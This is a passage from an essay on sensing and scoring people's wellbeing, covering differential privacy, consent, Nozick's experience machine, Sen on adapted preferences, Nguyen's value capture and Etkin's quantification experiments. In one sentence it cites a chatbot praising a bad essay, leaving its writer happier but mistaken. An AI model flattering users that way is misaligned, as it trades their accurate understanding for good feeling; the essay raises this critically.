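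Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published figure. It guarantees that changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the nurse's answer can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

A standard method of protecting privacy adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × 10/(nε) to the average of n answers on a 0 to 10 scale. With 1,540 people and ε = 1, that standard deviation is 0.009 points. The sampling error is 0.051 points, so the noise increases the margin of error by less than 2 per cent. A health ministry can therefore protect everyone in its sample this way with almost no loss of precision.

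People who do not trust the ministry can have their phones add the noise before sending their answers. The noise on each answer then has a standard deviation of 14 points, so a person whose true answer is 3 might send 17 or −11. Nobody can learn much from one such answer, but the noise cancels across many people, and an average of about 78,000 answers would be as precise as the average of the original 1,540.

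The protection weakens if the same people answer repeatedly. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε add up, so 52 weekly averages at ε = 1 give a yearly total of 52. To keep the yearly total at 1, the ministry would have to give each week an ε of 1/52, which would increase the noise to 0.48 points, about nine times the sampling error. It could avoid this by drawing a new sample every week, which would take about 80,000 people a year, each answering once. It is therefore easier to protect people's privacy in a national average by asking many people once than by sensing a few continuously.

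Differential privacy cannot protect someone in this way from a service that steers her. If the videos change noticeably when the nurse is sad, they depend strongly on her data, and anyone who sees the videos and knows the rule for choosing them can infer her mood. The method suits description and evaluation, where one person's reading should hardly affect the result, but it conflicts with targeting, where the result should depend on that reading.

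Supporters of dense sensing can also ask people for permission. But permission means little at work if refusing puts someone's job at risk. David Choffnes, one of the Northeastern researchers, says monitored workers often have no choice about data collection. A device like the one in Meta's application would also record the voices of the wearer's friends and colleagues, who have not consented.

Sharing wellbeing data can stop being a free choice once enough people do it. Suppose an insurer offers a refund to customers who share good readings. Those who are doing best share first. The insurer can then infer that the rest are doing worse on average and raise their premiums, which gives the healthiest of them a reason to share too. As this continues, refusing to share increasingly suggests a bad reading. A rule against using wellbeing data to set premiums would protect people who refuse more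 than a consent form would.

Some of the problem disappears if workers help decide how the system operates. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies quoted in The Irish Times, thinks workers will object less if employers involve them in the decision. He also thinks cameras that track expressions could be useful if nobody uses them for "negative feedback". Workers sometimes win changes by objecting. Meta says it scaled back a plan to record its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes after they complained in 2026.

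It is safest for the person being sensed to keep the readings and decide what to do about them. The nurse could store her sleep data on her phone, notice that she tends to sleep badly after watching disaster clips late at night, and set her own cut-off time. No company needs to have a score for her, and she can ignore a reading if it is wrong. This is less convenient, because she has to notice the pattern and act on it herself.

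Her control also depends on who owns the company that makes the device. The start-up Limitless sold 10,000 AI pendants in 24 hours in 2024, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Creating a New AI Wearable*. Meta later bought the company and stopped selling the original pendant. A wearer who chose a small start-up can therefore end up dealing with one of the world's largest advertising companies, unless the device works without its maker's servers and lets her delete its recordings.

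## Goods that sensors miss and goods that measuring changes

If the student nurse kept her readings on her own phone, in an app that no company controls, most of the privacy problem would go away, but the readings might still give her a poor picture of how her life is going. Critics who say that sensors miss what matters may mean that some goods leave no trace in how a person feels or behaves, that people neglect goods that are harder to count, or that measuring an experience changes it. Critics often treat these as one claim, but extra sensors could ease one of these problems and make another worse.

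### Lives that feel the same from the inside

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. Neuropsychologists would stimulate her brain so that she seemed to be making a friend or writing a great novel while she floated in a tank. She would believe it was all real. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them, and because we want to be a certain kind of person. If so, something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. A sensor that measured only happiness, even perfectly, would miss this and give the woman in the tank an excellent score.

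Hedonists reply that people may refuse because they fear that the machine will break down, or because they are attached to the lives they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested the role of attachment in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he gave no details of the real life waiting for them, nearly half chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's case, though about half were still willing to give up everything familiar for the sake of reality. Hedonists also say that what people want can differ from what is good for them, and that we value truth mainly because false beliefs usually lead to trouble.

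A different comparison, between two nurses whose lives feel exactly alike, avoids the worry about attachment. One has friends who love her, while the other's friends are actors paid through an app to be kind, and she never finds out. Hedonists must say that both lives are equally good for the women living them. Many people find that hard to believe, which hedonists explain by saying that we can't help imagining the day she finds out. Better sensors cannot settle the dispute, because both sides predict identical readings from the two women. The payments in the actors' bank accounts would reveal the deception, but the sensors miss it because they monitor the nurse rather than the actors.

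The economist Amartya Sen argues that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, one of the most deprived groups in the country. Sen concludes that we should look at what people are able to do and be, including whether they can eat well, read and move about freely.

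Adaptation can also make a good policy look harmful. Suppose satisfaction depends on the gap between what a woman has and what she expects, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A woman who has 3 and expects 3 has no gap, while a woman who has 7 and expects 9 is 2 points short, so help targeted by a satisfaction sensor would go to the woman who has more. The poorer woman then learns from a campaign that girls in the next district go to school, and her expectations rise to 6. Her satisfaction drops by 3 points at once and recovers only if her life improves, which may take years, so researchers running a six-month trial would conclude that the campaign did harm.

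Hedonists can reply that adaptation is rarely complete. Hunger hurts even when people don't complain about it, so the widows may have suffered without saying so. If they did, Sen's example counts against questionnaires more than against hedonism, and a sensor that measured pain from the body might have worked better. But a sensor trained on the widows' answers would have classified their symptoms as signs of good health.

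How much this matters depends on the good. Sensors will pick up some losses of autonomy, because people usually feel frustrated when someone blocks their plans, but they will miss the loss when a service removes options before its users think of them. They may also miss a loss of truth, as when a chatbot praises a bad essay and leaves its writer happier but mistaken. Hedonists count these as losses only if they eventually make someone feel worse. Lehman and Ngo come close to that view in their essay for The Gradient, arguing that democracy, education and fairness have value only through their effects on lived experience. Their idea of lived experience includes meaning as well as pleasure, but Nozick's machine could supply a feeling of meaning too.

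Justice depends on how people fare and how others treat them, so one person's readings can't reveal it. With everyone's readings, an analyst could see whether one group was doing much worse than another, but the gap would look too small if the worse-off group had adapted to its circumstances. If an employer rejects a nurse because of her race and she never learns why, sensors on her body can't distinguish the discrimination from an ordinary disappointment.

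Ecosystems and future people are a simpler case, because hedonists, like everyone else, object that the sensors miss them. Some philosophers think a wetland has value of its own. Hedonists usually disagree, but they count the feelings of the animals that live there and of people who will be born in 2090. If only living people wear the sensors, the data will include neither group. Suppose a city drains the wetland to build a popular waterfront. Its residents' readings may rise for decades before the floods come. Biologists can count species and engineers can estimate flood risk, which would cover much of what is at stake. Someone still has to decide how to weigh residents' good mood today against flood damage in 2090.

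### When the score becomes the goal

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it gave them too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He thinks steps won out because the Fitbit measured them clearly, while no device did the same for art or friendship.

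Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. In a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says "the simplified version takes over". This can happen without her noticing. An academic may sincerely say she values understanding, yet judge every article she writes by its citation count.

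Capture goes further than the distorted incentives in Holmström and Milgrom's model. In that model, a teacher who neglects curiosity to earn a bonus still cares about it, and would return to it if the bonus ended. A captured teacher has come to believe that good teaching means high scores. Capture could even make a bad metric look accurate. If the nurse starts to care about her sleep score for its own sake, a high score will please her, and her reported satisfaction will track the score more closely. A validation study would then find a stronger correlation, but only because her goal had moved towards the measure.

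Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of a magazine's rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as legal research or serving a local community, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most schools gave up those missions to focus on what the ranking formula counted, mainly new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment. Most applicants in online discussions seemed to take for granted that they should attend the highest-ranked school that admitted them. This is only partial evidence of capture, because employers use the rankings too, so an applicant who thinks only about rank may simply want a job.

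A better example for dense sensing is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, the committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to raise their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Prestige is a kind of reward, so this is not a pure case either. But it suggests that a warning about the limits of a wellbeing dashboard would have little effect on how people use it.

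Nguyen thinks choosing better metrics will seldom solve the problem, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. His example is the hide, an old English unit equal to the land that would support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so people could use it to judge how many families a piece of land would support, but only locals could measure it. An acre is much less informative to a family, but any official can check it, so large states adopted acres. Individuals have little need for numbers that strangers can compare. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, and his trips left him rested and happy.

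The main objection is that clear metrics help people do what they already want. People buy Fitbits because they expect the step count to get them out of the house, and overcoming weakness of will seems to increase their control over their lives. Nguyen accepts that capture is often voluntary, that its benefits sometimes justify its costs, and that large collective projects such as vaccination need simple shared targets. He also doesn't consider someone captured if her own values control how she uses a metric. She might follow her step count for a few months, ask whether her body feels better, and give up the device if it doesn't. But he has heard many people say that they began this way and years later had forgotten what the steps were for.

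The objection is stronger for step counts than for a general wellbeing score. Nobody seriously believes steps are all that matters in a good life, but a score built from forty signals can look like a complete measure of one.

### Counting steps and watching one's mood

Measuring an activity can also make it less enjoyable for people who aren't trying to raise the number. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments on people doing things they normally enjoy. In the simplest, 105 students coloured in shapes for ten minutes. Half saw a counter on a screen that went up each time they finished a shape, and nobody's pay depended on the count. Other experiments used pedometers or displayed the number of pages read. Participants then rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

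| Activity | People | Amount done without a count | Amount done with a count | Enjoyment without | Enjoyment with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 105 | 6.9 shapes | 8.7 shapes | 5.13 | 4.63 |
| Walking, count chosen by participants | 91 | 1,100 steps | 2,900 steps | 5.33 | 4.82 |
| Walking | 100 | 1,500 steps | 3,200 steps | 5.21 | 4.47 |
| Reading | 310 | 13.4 pages | 16.1 pages | 5.97 | 5.19 |
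| Reading, online | 236 | 10.6 pages | 12.6 pages | 5.64 | 5.27 |
| Reading, count optional | 66 | 14.4 pages | 16.7 pages | 5.37 | 4.68 |

The step counts are typical values converted from Etkin's logarithms. The enjoyment figures from the experiment with 310 people cover only those who did not read an introduction describing reading as fun or useful. The page counts from the online experiment exclude people who were also memorising a number.

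Each time, people with a count did more of the activity but enjoyed it less. Independent judges also rated the colouring done with a counter as less creative. In the second walking experiment, students who checked their steps felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day (4.59, compared with 5.18). Etkin's explanation is that a count makes a pastime feel like work. The page count no longer reduced enjoyment when she described reading as useful and educational, and it seemed to increase enjoyment slightly when she gave people the goal of reading as many pages as possible. Distraction is a less likely cause, because in a follow-up with 160 people the counter still lowered enjoyment compared with a group that saw a changing letter.

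The results agree with one another, but each is fragile on its own. Two of the six drops in enjoyment narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the drop among the 236 online readers was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the smallest experiment, 16 of the 33 people without a count chose to go on reading, compared with 9 of the 33 with one. By a standard test, chance would produce a difference this large about 8 per cent of the time, although Etkin reports 4 per cent. The walking figures are also odd, because a glance at a counter seems unlikely to more than double how far people walk. Some of the comparison group may have left their pedometers in a bag. All the experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, so they don't show what happens after a year.

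Counting steps made walking less enjoyable even for people who chose to have them counted. Nearly everyone whom Etkin offered a working pedometer accepted it, and they still enjoyed walking less than the comparison group. Of 104 other people she asked, 88 per cent wanted their steps counted, and on average they expected the count to make walking more enjoyable.

Monitoring one's own happiness may similarly reduce it. In a 2003 chapter, *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, chosen because listeners may not be sure whether they like it. Some people only listened. Others tried to feel as happy as possible, continually moved a slider to show how happy they were, or did both. Everyone rated their mood before and after, on nine-point scales and by adjusting a cartoon face from a frown to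 a smile. Using the slider lowered happiness on both measures, while trying to be happy mainly lowered the numerical ratings.

Schooler and colleagues call these results preliminary and suggest that the people with sliders may have felt no worse than the rest, but noticed more accurately how little they were enjoying Stravinsky. The chapter also reports a survey of 475 people before and after New Year's Eve 1999, in which 83 per cent enjoyed the evening less than they had expected. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell 2.4 points below expectations among those planning a big party, compared with 0.9 among those planning nothing. But people who expect a wonderful evening have more room for disappointment, and the survey included no question about whether they had monitored their mood.

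Later studies are more encouraging, although none repeats the slider experiment. *Can you will yourself happier?* (Jarrett, 2013) describes two experiments by Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon, who suspected that Stravinsky's music explained the earlier result. Among 167 people, those who tried to improve their mood while listening to upbeat music by Copland were in a better mood afterward than those who just listened. In the other experiment, 68 people visited a laboratory five times over two weeks to hear music they had picked from a list, and only those who tried to become happier did so. The researchers had told them that trying would help and the others that it could backfire, which may have influenced their answers. Both experiments tested trying to be happy rather than monitoring happiness.

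*How Does More Attention to Subjective Well-Being Affect Subjective Well-Being?* (Ludwigs, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of something closer to dense sensing, with 129 and 120 people. In each, one group reported their feelings on a phone four times a day for two weeks and kept a daily diary, while a comparison group answered only three surveys. Wellbeing scores were higher at later surveys than at the first. That is some evidence against serious harm, but scores can rise for reasons unrelated to tracking. In the first study, people with Android phones did the tracking and people without them formed the comparison group, so assignment was not random. The researchers also excluded anyone whose life satisfaction had changed a great deal, which could have hidden large harms. They expect tracking to be bad for people with depression, who may dwell on their low scores.

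Passive sensing probably avoids much of this if nobody shows the wearer the results. In both of Etkin's walking experiments, the comparison group also wore pedometers, but she had taped the lids shut and told them she only wanted to know whether the devices were comfortable. This group enjoyed walking more than the people who could see their step counts, even though the pedometers counted everyone's steps all day. This fits the research on workplace monitoring, which linked monitoring to stress mainly where workers got feedback. But Etkin had no group without pedometers, and her comparison group did not know that anyone was counting their steps, whereas a service that asks for proper consent has to tell people what it measures.

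This puts privacy at odds with enjoyment. The nurse's data are safest if she keeps and reads them herself, but seeing the numbers may make her enjoy the activities less. A sleep score may do little harm when she is already trying to rest before an exam, but a weekly count of evenings with friends could make those evenings feel like a task. Passive sensing also still relies on asking people some questions, which makes them pay attention to their own mood.

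### What the proposed safeguards would fix

Lehman and Ngo expect wellbeing measures to go wrong and suggest ways to limit the damage. They want a variety of metrics, including some designed for particular cultures, which they call "metric federalism". This is mainly a remedy for crowding out. If the Fitbit owners had also had a Friendbit, they would have been more likely to go to dinner. More metrics help with truth or ecosystems only if some of them measure things outside the user, and the extra metrics might make more of the user's pastimes feel like work. Nguyen's "value federalism" is more radical. He would keep shared targets for matters such as climate change and leave people to work out their own values in fitness, music or family life, where a common metric may do more harm than good.

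Lehman and Ngo also say that nobody should optimise the measures directly. This is probably their most useful proposal for goods that leave no trace in feelings, because it doesn't require anyone to detect the good. The theorem on omitted attributes predicts severe losses under full optimisation, and a system that optimises less hard should destroy less of what its designers left out. Yet Lehman and Ngo also suggest training AI models on therapists' feedback about wellbeing, and using short-term proxies, such as time spent absorbed in an activity, for effects that take decades. A model trained that way is optimising a wellbeing measure, even if a therapist's judgement is much better than a pulse reading. The proposals are compatible only if developers keep some measures out of training and use them to check the results.

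Their next safeguard is to revise measures as people discover faults in them. This works well when a fault causes complaints, but the widows in Sen's example did not complain, and neither would the nurse with the paid friends. People whose values a metric has captured may even resist a correction that lowers their scores. Revision therefore needs evidence from outside the measure, such as medical examinations of the widows.

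Open interviews conducted by AI are the most interesting of these ideas, because they challenge Nguyen's account of why metrics are crude. He attributes the loss of detail to the methods institutions now use to combine information. An official could not visit every farm to work out how many hides it had, but an AI model could interview a million nurses and follow up on whatever each of them raised. One nurse might say she feels calm because she has given up on her exam, a reason no questionnaire had covered. Lehman and Ngo argue that this flexibility means technology no longer has to sacrifice context for scale. That seems right for describing people's lives, but it is less true for ranking hospitals or training a model, because the interviews must then be turned into numbers that are comparable across people, which loses much of the detail.

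Interviews can also detect some goods that don't affect mood, since the nurse can say that she objects to an unfair rota even if it suits her. But they cannot reveal what she doesn't know. An interviewer could tell a deprived woman what other women have and ask again, but that would change her expectations as well as record them. Sen might welcome the change, even though the woman's satisfaction would fall. Reflecting on their mood in a conversation every few months should disturb people far less than tracking it with a slider. Schooler and colleagues suggest something similar, comparing people to a pilot who mostly relies on the autopilot and occasionally takes the controls.

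The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being*, guidance for developers of AI that responds to emotions, warns against treating wellbeing as constant cheerfulness. People choose to watch horror films, and they value awe and love as well as amusement. The guidance advises developers to increase positive emotions on balance without reducing the variety of emotions people feel. This would keep developers from maximizing smiles, which are easy to measure, at the expense of other emotions. It does not answer Nozick's objection, because his experience machine could supply any mix of emotions, including grief and terror. A service could also follow the guidance by showing the nurse a sad film each week while steering her away from a dying friend, which would preserve the variety of her emotions but deprive her of the chance to say goodbye.

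The guidance also lists measures of things other than feelings, including whether users' beliefs agree with facts that nearly all experts accept, whether users still consent after hearing the risks again, and whether they engage in harmful behaviour such as pollution. These partly cover truth, autonomy and the environment. They leave out private truths, such as whether someone's friends are sincere, and a service could still shape what its users consent to. The Hume Initiative also wants developers to use several complementary measures and ensure that gains on one don't come at the expense of another, which is a stricter rule than adding the scores together.

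Two of its recommendations bear on the effects of measuring itself. It asks developers of large services to measure random samples of users, with at least 10,000 people a day for the riskiest services that have more than a million daily users, so most people would go unmeasured on any given day. It also recommends randomised tests, before release, of how an algorithm affects wellbeing. But if both groups in such a test wear the same sensors and answer the same questions, any harm from the measuring will be equal in both and won't appear in the difference between them. To detect that harm, developers would need a third group that they leave alone until a single survey at the end.
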